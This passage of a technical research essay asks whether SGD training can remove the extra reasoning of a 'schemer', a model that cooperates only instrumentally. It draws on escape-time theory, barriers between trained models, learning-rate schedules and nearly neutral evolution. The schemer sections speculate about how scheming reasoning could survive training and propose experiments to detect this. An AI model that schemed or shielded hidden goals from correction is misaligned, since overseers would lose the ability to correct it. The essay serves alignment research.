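With these settings, the average wait to cross a barrier equals the length of the run when the barrier is 4.7 times the temperature. For a run a thousand times longer, that multiple is only 11.6. The temperature in the earlier example of a large model was 10⁻¹⁰ nats, so the highest barrier that a run could be expected to cross is about 5×10⁻¹⁰ nats, which is 60,000 times smaller than the reference penalty.

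Networks do sometimes escape from a worse solution to a better one. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a network that started trapped in a less accurate state stayed there for about 1,500 passes through the data, then moved to a better one, and its test error fell sharply. A network that didn't start in a trap reached the better state quickly.

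### Escape when the noise follows the curvature

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, replaced Kramers' uniform noise with something closer to SGD's. Near a minimum, the covariance of a minibatch's noise is approximately H/B, the Hessian divided by the batch size. They checked this in a small classifier of handwritten digits and found a correlation of up to 0.999 between the two matrices. A direction with curvature h therefore has a temperature of about ηh/(2B), and the average wait becomes

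updates ≈ 2π/(η·h_b) · exp[(2B·b/η)·(s/h_a + (1 − s)/h_b)]

The curvatures are those along the escape route, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route. Batch size, learning rate and curvature are now all inside the exponential. With η = 0.2, h = 0.01 and batches of 100 examples, the temperature is 10⁻⁵, as in the table. By our calculation, these changes have the following effects on the wait at the lower barrier:

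- Doubling the batch size raises it from 470,000 to 69 million updates.
- Halving the learning rate raises it to 138 million.
- Doubling both curvatures cuts it to 19,000.

With a batch of a million tokens, treated as independent examples, the exponent would be 50,000, and the run would never cross.

Xie and colleagues conclude that SGD favours flat minima exponentially, whereas uniform noise favours them only polynomially. SGD's preference for flatness could easily outweigh a small δ. For δ = 3×10⁻⁵, a barrier 0.01 nats high and s equal to one half, we calculate that a higher-loss basin only 0.6% flatter along the escape route holds the weights as long as the lower-loss one does.

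To test the formula, Xie and colleagues timed escapes from a minimum of a standard ten-dimensional test function and from valleys in the loss of very small networks, which had two layers of width 10 and were trained on four tabular datasets. They repeated each escape 100 times and varied the curvature by rescaling the weights. The logarithm of the escape rate changed with batch size, learning rate and curvature as the formula predicts, for escape times between 50 and 100,000 updates. They also tested logistic regression, but its loss has no second valley, so that test presumably timed departures from a region without a barrier. None of the tests compared two valleys with nearly equal losses.

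The preference for flat minima also has exceptions. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) constructs a loss surface on which SGD ends in the sharper minima even when it starts in a flat one. In another example, escape can be made arbitrarily slow at every learning rate.

### Power laws and sudden jumps

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, object that the exponential formulas ignore how the noise changes with the loss. If a model fits every example perfectly, its gradients are all zero and SGD cannot move, yet a formula with constant noise still predicts escape. For squared error, they derive noise proportional to the loss itself. Escape then depends on the ratio between the loss at the top of the barrier, L_s, and the loss at the bottom of the basin, L_a:

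rate ∝ (L_s/L_a)^−(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2)

Here n is the number of sharply curved directions, and escape is easier when n is larger. If the bracket in the exponent equals 50, a barrier that rises 0.01 above a minimum with a loss of 0.001 slows escape by a factor of 10⁵², while the same barrier above a minimum with a loss of 1 slows it by a factor of 1.6.

This dispute matters less for a language model. Text is unpredictable, so the loss stays near 2 nats, and a barrier of 0.01 nats changes the ratio very little. When b is small compared with L_a, the power law is nearly the same as e^(−b/T) with T = ηhL_a/B. The two theories may give different temperatures, but both predict that the wait grows exponentially with the height of a small barrier.

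Mori and colleagues tested their formula by recording how long the loss took to exceed a chosen threshold, but they did not observe any crossings. They ran the test first in linear regression, which has a single minimum, and then in a network with ten hidden units. The network's times matched the predicted power law when they set n to 9, but they could estimate n only roughly from the curvatures. The results support the idea that noise grows with loss, but they are weak evidence about passing from one basin to another.

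In a third account, the time SGD takes to leave a basin does not depend on the height of the barrier. *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that gradient noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are much more common than under a normal distribution. The chance of a jump longer than x falls roughly as x^−α, with α below 2, so SGD can leave a basin in one jump instead of climbing out. The escape time depends on the basin's width and on α, and doubling the width makes it less than four times longer.

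Xie and colleagues dispute the measurement behind this account. It pooled the noise of all the weights as if every weight had the same distribution, and a mixture of normal distributions with very different spreads can look heavy-tailed. When they measured the noise across minibatches, it looked normal for batches larger than about 16. Pooling could also explain why *A Tail-Index Analysis* found that larger batches hardly changed α, since the noise would still have a different spread for different weights.

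Gradient clipping, a common safeguard in language-model training, limits the size of each update and further weakens the explanation based on jumps. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) shows that escape then depends on how many maximum-length jumps it takes to leave the basin. If the edge is 1 unit away and jumps are capped at 0.3, escape takes at least four jumps, close enough together that the weights don't slide back in between.

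According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), nobody has measured which of these laws holds in language-model pre-training. A large run would have much chance of crossing a barrier only under the jump account, and the evidence for that account is the most doubtful.

### Are there barriers between large networks?

Researchers usually measure the barrier between two sets of weights along the straight line connecting them, as the highest loss on the line minus the average of the losses at its ends. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, measured this barrier for pairs of independently trained Pythia language models.

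Part of such a barrier is an artefact of symmetry. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes a network's weights but not its outputs, so two similar networks can seem far apart. Li and Shen therefore searched for transformations of both models that preserve their outputs and lower the loss along the line between them.

| Pythia model | Barrier between original weights (nats) | Barrier after alignment (nats) |
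|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 9.89 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |

The aligned barrier stayed low for Pythia at 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, so size alone does not determine it. The lowest of these barriers, 0.18 nats, is 6,000 times the reference penalty, and SGD would not cross it at any temperature considered here. Li and Shen call it near zero, which is fair if the aim is to merge models.

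The barrier along a straight line between two solutions gives only an upper limit on the height that must be crossed, because a curved path may go around it. The existence of such low-loss paths between separately trained solutions is called mode connectivity. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) stresses that networks along a path make different predictions on new data, so they are not merely copies of one solution. However, some of the evidence is less general than it looks. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) points out that a well-known pair of connected ImageNet classifiers had both been fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

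The clearest theoretical guarantee that solutions are connected is for very wide networks that can fit their data exactly. In narrower networks, according to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), the set of zero-loss solutions can split into separate pieces, and two optimizers can end in different pieces with a barrier between them. Language models never reach zero loss on text, so neither result applies to them directly.

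SGD may be unable to cross a path between solutions even if the loss never rises along it. By Xie's formula, noise vanishes in perfectly flat directions, so SGD barely diffuses along them. Di Carlo and colleagues found another kind of barrier, a rise in curvature in the middle of their paths. In their experiments, smaller batches and larger learning rates drove models back to the ends of the path faster, and Adam and momentum were more strongly affected by the curvature than plain SGD was.

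More noise does not make this kind of barrier easier to cross, because the barrier's height is proportional to the temperature. If a thousand directions are each 2% more sharply curved at the middle of the path, the barrier is (T/2) × 1,000 × ln 1.02, or 9.9T. By Kramers' formula, this barrier makes crossing take about 20,000 times longer at any temperature (our calculation).

### How early a run's outcome is fixed

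Barriers are less of an obstacle between solutions from the same run. *Model Merging* (2026) describes the standard experiment, in which Frankle and colleagues copied a network at different points in training, trained the copies on differently ordered data and measured the barrier between the results. Copies made at the start usually ended in different basins, but image classifiers copied after an early point in training ended with no significant barrier between them.

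In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made the test more precise by training both copies on the same data in the same order and slightly changing the weights of one, so that any divergence came from that change. In a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a large barrier by the end. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only a change about 10% as large as the initial weights still produced a barrier. Reordering neurons to align the two networks did not reduce the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions.

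Using a wider, shallower network and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start made runs more stable, but even both changes together did not remove the early sensitivity. Adam made runs less stable.

Di Carlo and colleagues repeated Frankle's experiment and also measured curvature. As they split the two copies later in training, the barrier in loss disappeared before the rise in curvature did. Noise can therefore still keep each copy near its own end of the path between them even when there is no loss barrier along it.

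Long shared pre-training does not guarantee that fine-tuned language models end in the same basin. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on five tasks, starting from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pre-training steps. On two of the tasks, the last checkpoint produced the largest barriers. They found a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned later OLMo checkpoints on school mathematics problems.

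The method of fine-tuning matters too. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) used LoRA, which restricts changes to a few directions in each weight matrix, and measured barriers that grew with training but stayed below 0.35. The paper concludes from this that the models never left the pretrained basin. But 0.35 is over 10,000 times the reference penalty if the loss is in nats, and staying below it is little evidence of whether SGD could travel between the models.

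Early training also affects later results in pre-training. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters and varied only the data in the first half of the run. Models that began on a different kind of data ended with a substantially higher loss on English. A barrier between solutions could explain this, but the models may instead have used up capacity on the earlier data.

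Models in the same basin can still behave differently. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes groups of classifiers whose weights could be mixed in any proportion without raising the loss much. All the classifiers were accurate, but each group had only a small number of correct predictions in common. A schemer and a non-schemer could therefore share a basin despite their different motives.

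### Does a barrier protect a schemer?

Nobody has measured the barrier around a schemer, so the arguments on both sides are speculative.

One argument against a barrier is that a network's weights are continuous, so SGD can shrink a circuit's output a little at a time. A schemer's extra reasoning could also shrink gradually, with the model reasoning about its situation on fewer tokens, taking fewer steps, or relying more on a stored conclusion. If each change frees some capacity for the task, the loss falls with each one. In a model with billions of weights, a barrier would have to block every way out of the basin to stop training from removing the reasoning.

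The barrier may also be lower because of when scheming begins. A model can scheme only once it understands that it is in training, which probably happens well after the unstable start of pre-training. If so, the scheming and non-scheming models would be late forks of the same run, and in image classifiers such forks usually end with no significant barrier between them. This is a reason to doubt that the barrier is as high as those between independent runs. But a much lower barrier could still stop SGD, and the fine-tuning results for BERT and OLMo weaken the analogy with image classifiers.

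The opposing argument is that a schemer's good performance depends on its reasoning. If SGD weakens the model's conclusion that cooperating serves its goal before the model has another reason to do the task, performance drops. Suppose that removing half of the reasoning saves half of the reference penalty, or 1.5×10⁻⁵ nats per token, but the model now sometimes fails to cooperate and loses 1 nat on each token where it fails. Failing on one token in 67,000 cancels the saving. If it fails on one token in a hundred, the barrier is about 0.01 nats per token high.

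Training could avoid this barrier by building a direct motive to do the task before removing the reasoning. But, as in Hubinger's argument that scheming is stable, the gradient doesn't favor a new motive while the schemer already performs well. The weights would first have to drift at random across a plateau of flat loss, and the earlier example of a large model suggests that this could take far longer than a training run lasts.

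The argument for gradual change therefore seems stronger for shortening a schemer's reasoning than for eliminating it. A schemer can come to reach the same conclusion in fewer steps without cooperating less along the way. Removing the conclusion requires something else to take its place, which makes a barrier or plateau more plausible.

### Telling the cases apart

The most direct test would be to measure the loss along a straight line in weight space from a schemer to a non-schemer trained from the same checkpoint. An experimenter could mix the two sets of weights in about twenty proportions and compare the losses on identical text. As calculated earlier, 100 million independent tokens are enough to detect the reference penalty if the change in loss varies between tokens by 0.1 nats. If the loss fell steadily along the line, that would rule out a loss barrier between the two models. If the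 loss rose at any point, that would show only that the straight path is blocked, and the experimenter would then have to search for a curved one.

Watching training remove a computation would be more informative, because it would also reveal plateaus and barriers from curvature. A planted side task could stand in for scheming if the model needs its result to do the main task. Once the model depends on that result, the experimenter would supply the answer as an extra input, add a known penalty for continuing to compute it, and record how long the computation survives. For plain SGD at a fixed learning rate, the theories above predict different patterns:

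| Observation | Steady downhill path | Plateau | Barrier in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty ten times larger | Removal about ten times faster | Little change in the time to cross the plateau | Little change until the penalty approaches the height of the barrier |
| Batch size doubled | About the same number of updates | About twice as many updates | Exponentially more updates |
| Removal in different runs | Gradual, at similar times | After a long delay that varies between runs | Sudden, at widely scattered times |

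Either a barrier or a plateau could explain runs in which the computation never disappears. The experimenter could distinguish them by restarting training from points along the path. Some runs restarted partway across a plateau would drift on to the downhill stretch, while almost all runs restarted on the near side of a barrier would slide back.

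## How learning-rate schedules change what can be resolved

Most of the calculations so far kept the learning rate constant, but developers change it during a run. Lowering it reduces the noise but also makes each update smaller, so the remaining steps may be too few to remove a computation that raises the loss, especially one that appears late.

### The common schedules

Almost every schedule begins with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises from zero to its peak η_max over the first few thousand updates. If x is the fraction of the remaining run that is complete, the usual ways to continue are:

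- **Cosine decay:** η = η_max·[0.55 + 0.45·cos(πx)], which falls smoothly to a tenth of the peak. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, list GPT-3, Chinchilla and Llama among the models whose developers used it.
- **Linear decay to zero:** η = η_max·(1 − x).
- **Warmup-stable-decay (WSD):** η stays at η_max until x reaches some value c, then falls, for example as η_max·(1 − x)/(1 − c). The final phase is called the cooldown.

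DeepSeek-V4's schedule roughly follows the warmup-stable-decay (WSD) shape. Cosine and linear decay require developers to fix the length of the run in advance, while WSD lets them decide later when to start the cooldown.

### Rivers and valleys

Under WSD, the loss falls slowly while the rate is constant and then drops sharply in the cooldown. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this by comparing the loss surface to a steep valley with a river at the bottom. In a simple version with two weights, the loss is

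L = ½hx² − μy

where x is the position across the valley, y is the position along the river, h is large and μ is small. Noise keeps x bouncing between the valley's sides, which adds an excess loss proportional to η. Meanwhile, y advances by ημ at each update. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth soon removes nine-tenths of the excess loss, but it also slows progress along the river to a tenth of its former speed. A high rate can therefore make good progress that the loss does not show until the cooldown.

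Wen and colleagues prove a similar result for many weights, in which progress along the river depends on the sum of the learning rates and the excess loss depends on the current rate. Their proof for SGD assumes that the river is straight and that no noise acts along it. The second assumption matters for a faint penalty because it excludes the noise that could hide the slope along the river.

To test this picture, they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model at a constant rate and measured the loss along a straight line between its weights at 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would between two points on opposite sides of a valley. When they lowered the rate over those 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly along the line. Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, found the same two shapes in a 160-million-parameter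 language model and a small image classifier. In both models, the loss surface also curved more sharply during the cooldown.

Wen and colleagues suggest that unpredictable tokens create the steep sides of the loss valley and predictable ones create the river. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented cities, some where nearly everyone had the same name and others where names varied. Compared with a constant learning rate, decay lowered the loss more on cities with varied names (a rank correlation of 0.39) and left it slightly higher on the predictable cities. If large models behave similarly, a loss penalty that falls mainly on predictable tokens would depend more on the high-learning-rate phase.

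The sharp drop in loss is not by itself evidence for a river valley, because *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) derives a similar drop from a theoretical bound for convex problems, in which the loss surface is a single bowl. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) prove in *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* that if noise shrinks in proportion to the gradient, plain SGD on a bowl-shaped loss converges at a constant rate and a cooldown gains nothing. Sign-based optimizers still need a cooldown, and so does SGD if some noise remains at the minimum. Some noise should remain there for language models, because text is unpredictable.

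### A drop thousands of times larger than the penalty

Bergsma and colleagues trained 610-million-parameter models on 20 tokens per parameter. At the same peak learning rate, the final loss was 2.768 nats with a constant rate, 2.591 with linear decay to a tenth of the peak, and 2.573 with linear decay to zero. The gap between the constant rate and decay to zero is 0.195 nats, or 6,500 times the reference penalty. If each schedule uses its own best peak, the gap shrinks to 0.140 nats, or nearly 4,700 times the penalty.

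Decaying the learning rate to zero seems to help mainly by reducing noise. In a smaller model trained on only 2 tokens per parameter, decay to zero did worse than decay to a tenth of the peak rate, presumably because the weights still had far to move. At 200 tokens per parameter, decay to zero did 1.6% better.

The choice among decaying schedules matters less. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes three schedules that ended with essentially the same loss, while Bergsma and colleagues found decay to zero 0.84% better than WSD in a longer run. Wen and colleagues saw a gap of at most 0.006 nats between cosine decay and their own variant of WSD, but even that is 200 times the reference penalty.

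Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, predict the whole loss curve from the schedule. Their formula is

L(t) = L₀ + A·S(t)^(−α) − R(t)

where S(t) is the sum of the learning rates so far, including warmup, and R(t) is the further reduction that comes from lowering the rate. In one experiment, they cut the rate from 3×10⁻⁴ to 9×10⁻⁵ and compared the loss with that of an uncut run at the same S. The reduction R grew over thousands of updates and levelled off at about 0.09 nats.

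The formula, fitted to three runs, predicted losses under other schedules with an average error of 0.004 to 0.005 nats. That accuracy is impressive for choosing a schedule, but the error is still 130 to 180 times the reference penalty.

### Why the noise does not hide the difference

Noise that adds 0.14 nats to the loss does not necessarily prevent SGD from resolving a penalty δ of 3×10⁻⁵ nats, because it can raise the loss of both solutions equally. If the noise-free losses are 2.50000 for the solution without the penalty and 2.50003 for the one with it, noise raises them to 2.64000 and 2.64003. The difference is still δ, and adding the same constant everywhere leaves the slope between the solutions unchanged.

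Comparing average losses at the high learning rate reveals the difference between the two solutions only if noise adds nearly the same amount to each loss. If noise added 0.02% more to the lean solution's loss, it would cancel the difference.

In SGD, gradient noise pushes the weights away from sharply curved regions, and this push can cancel the faint slope created by a small loss difference δ. The push is proportional to the learning rate, but the slope is not. If the two balance exactly at the peak learning rate, the slope will be ten times stronger than the push when the rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak. By then, however, each update also moves the weights much less.

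### Averaging weights instead of lowering the rate

Developers can also reduce noise by averaging several successive sets of weights from late in a run. The first update in that window affects nearly all of the sets and the last affects only one, so the average scales each update by a factor that falls steadily toward zero. *Nucleus-Image* (2026), a report on an image generator, notes that plain averaging therefore corresponds to linear decay of the learning rate.

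In practice, averaging weights does not fully match a learning-rate cooldown, because the gradients are still computed at weights that fluctuate under the high rate. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), averaging greatly improved a 210-million-parameter model trained at a constant rate but did not reach the loss of a cooldown. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes using averaged checkpoints to judge a large model's quality before its cooldown. Averaging helped less once the rate began to fall.

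Averaging the weights helps when the gradient is weak, because the run itself can continue at full speed. An average over the last 2,500 updates lags the latest weights by about 1,250 updates. In the toy model with one weight, this lag is less than 1% of the path to the lean solution.

### The sum of learning rates as a budget

When the learning rate varies, a constant slope μ moves a weight under plain SGD by a total, leaving out noise, of

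μ·(η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)

so the sum of the learning rates is a budget for movement. Under Adam, the same sum multiplies the rescaled slope.

The table applies this to the toy model, with a slope of 3×10⁻⁵ and a path of length 1. All three runs have 350,000 updates, a peak learning rate of 0.2 and a warmup of 3,500 updates. In the last four columns, we calculate how much of the path the weight can cover, depending on when the computation first appears.

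| Schedule | Sum of rates | From the start | From halfway | With 20% of updates left | With 10% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to a tenth | 38,500 | 115% | 28% | 5% | 2% |
| Linear to zero | 35,000 | 105% | 27% | 4% | 1% |
| WSD, cooldown over the last 20% | 62,700 | 188% | 84% | 21% | 5% |

Training can remove a computation that is present from the start under all three schedules. If the computation first appears with 20% of the updates left, removing it completely by the end of training would require a penalty about 5 times the reference value under WSD and 24 times under linear decay.

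The remaining data may still contain enough information. When the learning rate η varies, the accumulated signal-to-noise ratio is the ratio at one update multiplied by Ση/√(Ση²), with the sums taken over updates. Over a whole run, linear decay to zero halves the movement compared with a constant rate but lowers the accumulated ratio by only 13%. In the toy model, with a ratio of 0.01 per update, the last 20% of the run still gives an accumulated ratio of 2.3. During that period, the weight usually moves in the right direction but covers only 4% of the path.

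Comparing schedules at the same peak learning rate makes linear decay look worse than it is, because decay lets developers use a higher peak. In Bergsma's 610-million-parameter models, the best peak for linear decay to zero was about eight times the best constant rate. Linear decay to zero averages half its peak, so the sum of the learning rates over the same number of steps was about four times as large.

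One result hints that the learning-rate budget late in training matters in practice. When the Index SLM developers raised the share of carefully selected data over the last 10% of training, benchmark scores improved under a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule but fell slightly under cosine decay. *Index SLM Technical Report* conjectures that the cosine schedule left too little learning rate for the model to adapt. The developers have not yet tested this explanation, and the new data presumably gave a far stronger signal than the penalty for a schemer's extra computation would.

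### How cooling fixes the choice of basin

Lowering the learning rate lowers SGD's effective temperature, so SGD can become unable to cross loss barriers before the temperature is low enough for a small loss difference δ to matter.

In the earlier example of barrier crossing, the average wait became longer than the run once the barrier was about five times the temperature. Suppose the run starts hot enough to cross a barrier of height b and then cools. Crossings stop when T is roughly b/5, so for basins of equal width the odds in favour of the lower-loss one stay at about

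e^(5δ/b) to 1

When the barrier is ten times the reference penalty, the odds favour the better basin by only about 1.6 to 1. If the learning rate then falls tenfold, the equilibrium odds would rise to about 150 to 1, but the weights can no longer reach equilibrium. When the barrier is a hundred times the penalty, the final odds are nearly even.

This matters only if the run is hot enough to cross the barrier. At the temperature of 10⁻¹⁰ nats in the earlier example of a large model, barriers far smaller than δ would block SGD even at the peak rate, and the cooldown would change little. Early training may already have fixed the basin, but the usual test for this is coarse. Frankle and colleagues, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), treat two copies of a network as sharing a basin if the error rises by less than 2 percentage points on the line between their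 weights.

The smooth fall in loss between the start and end of a cooldown suggests that SGD mostly descends into a basin it was already above. But a hump the size of the reference penalty would be hard to see next to such a large drop. The model at the start of the cooldown also doesn't fully determine the final one. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) summarizes experiments by Dremov and colleagues, who cooled copies of the same model on differently ordered data. Keeping the learning rate higher during the cooldown made the final models differ more from one another but lowered their average loss.

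### When did the computation arise?

To apply this to a real run, a developer needs to know when the computation that raises the loss first appeared, because only the learning rates after that point count toward removing it. A model can't scheme before it understands that it is in training, so for scheming, the sum of these learning rates may be much smaller than the sum over the whole run. The developer could test saved checkpoints for the computation, add up the learning rates after the earliest one that has it, and compare the total with d²/δ, where d is the length of the path that removes the computation and δ is the loss it adds. Later fine-tuning adds to the total if the computation still raises the loss there.

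If the budget is too small, a natural test is to return to a checkpoint from before the cooldown, train for longer at the peak rate, and then cool the model again. If no checkpoint from that phase was saved, raising the rate again on the finished model may also work. Wen and colleagues did this after short cooldowns and closely matched separate cosine runs, whereas models trained through a full cosine decay were worse starting points for further training. If the computation shrinks in proportion to the added learning rate, the original run ended too soon. If it stays the same size, the cause may be a barrier or a slope too faint to follow, and a longer run at the same rate is less likely to help.

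## When selection is too weak to matter: a comparison with molecular evolution

Population geneticists have long studied a similar question about how harmful a gene variant must be before natural selection reliably removes it. The answer depends on population size, because chance can outweigh a small disadvantage in a small population. Biologists have also worked out what happens when the disadvantage is a slight waste of energy, which closely parallels a schemer's extra computation.

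### How chance can spread a harmful mutation

Genetic drift is random change in how common a gene variant is, which happens because some individuals leave more offspring than others by luck. It corresponds to diffusion in the earlier discussion of SGD, where "drift" meant the steady movement that a slope causes. The selection coefficient s is a variant's relative advantage in reproduction, so carriers of a variant with s = −0.01 leave 1% fewer offspring on average. In this section, N is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of genetic drift. It is usually smaller than the actual population size.

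A new mutation starts in one individual and eventually either disappears or spreads to the whole population, which biologists call fixation. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, treated the variant's frequency x as a continuous random motion. In a haploid population, whose members carry one copy of each gene, selection changes x by an average of s·x(1 − x) per generation, and genetic drift adds a variance of x(1 − x)/N. A variant with starting frequency p then has a fixation probability of

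u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

A single new mutation has p = 1/N, which gives

u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

For a neutral mutation, with s = 0, this becomes 1/N. The table uses the formula for a population of a million.

| Size of s | N times s | Fixation of a harmful mutation, relative to a neutral one | Fixation of a beneficial mutation, relative to a neutral one |
|---|---|---|---|
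| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.31 | 2.3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 4×10⁻⁸ | 20 |

A harmful mutation spreads almost as often as a neutral one when s is well below 1/N, but practically never when s is ten times 1/N. Even a clearly beneficial mutation usually disappears, with a fixation probability of only about 2s.

The threshold is near 1/N because genetic drift fixes or eliminates a variant within roughly N generations. Over T generations, selection shifts the variant's frequency in proportion to sT and drift shifts it in proportion to √(T/N), so the signal-to-noise ratio grows as s√(NT). Since T is limited to about N, the ratio can't get much beyond Ns. SGD has no such time limit, so its signal can accumulate until the run ends or curvature erases it.

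### Nearly neutral mutations

In 1968 Kimura proposed that most molecular differences between species are neutral and spread by genetic drift. Tomoko Ohta extended this into the nearly neutral theory, which says that many mutations are slightly harmful, with s close to 1/N. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* gives the usual ranges: selection determines the outcome when Ns is well above 10, mutations behave as neutral when it is well below 1, and both selection and chance matter in between.

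The theory predicts that small populations accumulate more harmful changes. Endosymbionts, bacteria that live inside the cells of other organisms, are a natural test because their effective populations are small. The same study found that, across the whole genome, they had more radical amino acid replacements, which swap one building block of a protein for a chemically very different one.

Other forces can hide the pattern. *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* attributes the masking in birds to a copying bias that spreads the DNA letters G and C whether or not they help the organism. Weight decay could similarly hide the pattern in a test of SGD.

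A more basic objection is that selection may be too common for the neutral theory to hold. *Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?* compares the theory's claims, including the claim that selection on neighbouring genes can be ignored, with evidence from fruit flies. A variant can spread because it sits next to a beneficial one, a process called genetic draft. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* argues that draft doesn't stop most mutations from being nearly neutral by themselves. If anything, draft lowers the effective population size, so selection removes slightly harmful mutations even less efficiently.

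Small selection coefficients are also hard to verify. *Reversions mask the contribution of adaptive evolution in microbiomes* fitted a standard model to data from ten species of gut bacteria and got s ≈ 3.5×10⁻⁵ for about 90% of the mutations that change a protein. That is too small to measure in laboratory experiments, which can detect only effects above about 10⁻³. The paper argues against the fitted model, because so many slightly harmful mutations at once could eliminate the bacteria that carry the fewest, and proposes that beneficial mutations which later reverse explain the data better. In biology too, then, an inferred penalty of a few parts in a hundred thousand is weak evidence unless someone can rule out other explanations.

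### The drift barrier

Michael Lynch, an evolutionary biologist, applied Ohta's reasoning to how far selection can perfect a trait. As a trait improves, each further improvement brings less benefit. Once that benefit falls below about 1/N, genetic drift prevents further progress. Lynch calls this point the drift barrier. A schemer's reasoning might reach a similar point if training kept reducing the computation it uses.

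Most of the evidence concerns mutation rates. A variant that causes slightly more mutations does little harm to its carrier, and in sexual species it soon becomes separated from the mutations it caused. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* cites Lynch's estimate that selection against such a variant is about equal to the harm done by one generation's extra mutations. Small populations should therefore have higher mutation rates. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) reports this pattern for small insertions and deletions of DNA across 14 species. But according to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, it is less clear that the hypothesis explains differences among mammals, or even among vertebrates.

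*The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* makes a stronger objection. It estimated the barrier for several species and found that actual mutation rates were far higher, by a factor of more than 3,000 in baker's yeast and about 130 in fruit flies. The estimates depend on uncertain parameters, but gaps this large suggest that something other than genetic drift keeps mutation rates up. Disadvantages below the threshold are too small for selection to remove, but selection doesn't necessarily remove every larger one.

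### What a gene costs

Lynch and Marinov (2015), in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, asked when the energy spent on a gene is large enough for selection to act on. Lynch's later chapter *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022) explains the method. It counts costs in molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier. If a gene costs c and the cell's whole budget per division is C, the cell divides more slowly by a fraction c/C, and the disadvantage is

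s ≈ ln 2 · c/C ≈ 0.69·c/C

The ATP total includes what the cell uses directly and what it could have made from the diverted materials. The table shows our calculations from the chapter's figures for 1,000 base pairs of DNA that the cell copies but never uses. The last column compares s with the threshold, which is 1/N for haploid organisms and 1/(2N) for diploid ones, whose cells carry two copies of each gene.

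| Organism | Cost of the DNA (ATP) | Cell's budget (ATP) | s | N | s divided by the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 1×10⁵ | 3×10¹⁰ | 2×10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 230 |
| Yeast-sized cell | 3×10⁵ | 3×10¹² | 7×10⁻⁸ | 10⁶ to 10⁸ | 0.07 to 7 |
| Invertebrate | 6×10⁵ | 7.5×10¹³ | 5×10⁻⁹ | 10⁶ | 0.01 |
| Vertebrate with a small population | 6×10⁵ | 7.5×10¹³ | 5×10⁻⁹ | 10⁴ | 0.0001 |

Selection in bacteria can remove useless DNA that uses three millionths of the cell's energy budget. Larger organisms use more energy on the same length of DNA, but their cells have much larger energy budgets and their populations are smaller, so the DNA can accumulate.

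Using a gene takes much more energy than storing it. An average gene in the bacterium *E. coli* uses about 3×10⁷ ATP once the cell makes its proteins. That is 0.1% of the cell's energy budget, the same share as in Carlsmith's estimate for scheming, and about 70,000 times the threshold. A typical human gene that cells copy into RNA but never turn into protein would use three times as much energy, but by our calculation its disadvantage would be only about 2% of the threshold for a population of 10,000.

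Amino acids allow a test of the theory for differences near 10⁻⁵ of a cell's energy budget. Replacing the amino acid that takes the least energy to make with the one that takes the most, at a single position in an abundant bacterial protein, uses an extra 2×10⁻⁵ of that budget. Selection should be able to act on this difference in populations above about 40,000. In two bacteria, the average energy needed per amino acid falls by nearly 10% as proteins become more abundant, compared with only 1% in yeast and 3% in a flour beetle. This fits the theory, although some proteins may also be better able than others to do without the functions of amino acids that take more energy to make.

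These calculations assume that energy limits growth. *Effect of cellular nutrient economy on the evolution of genome size* compares them with the amounts of nitrogen and phosphorus needed to make DNA, which matter more than energy to plankton short of those nutrients.

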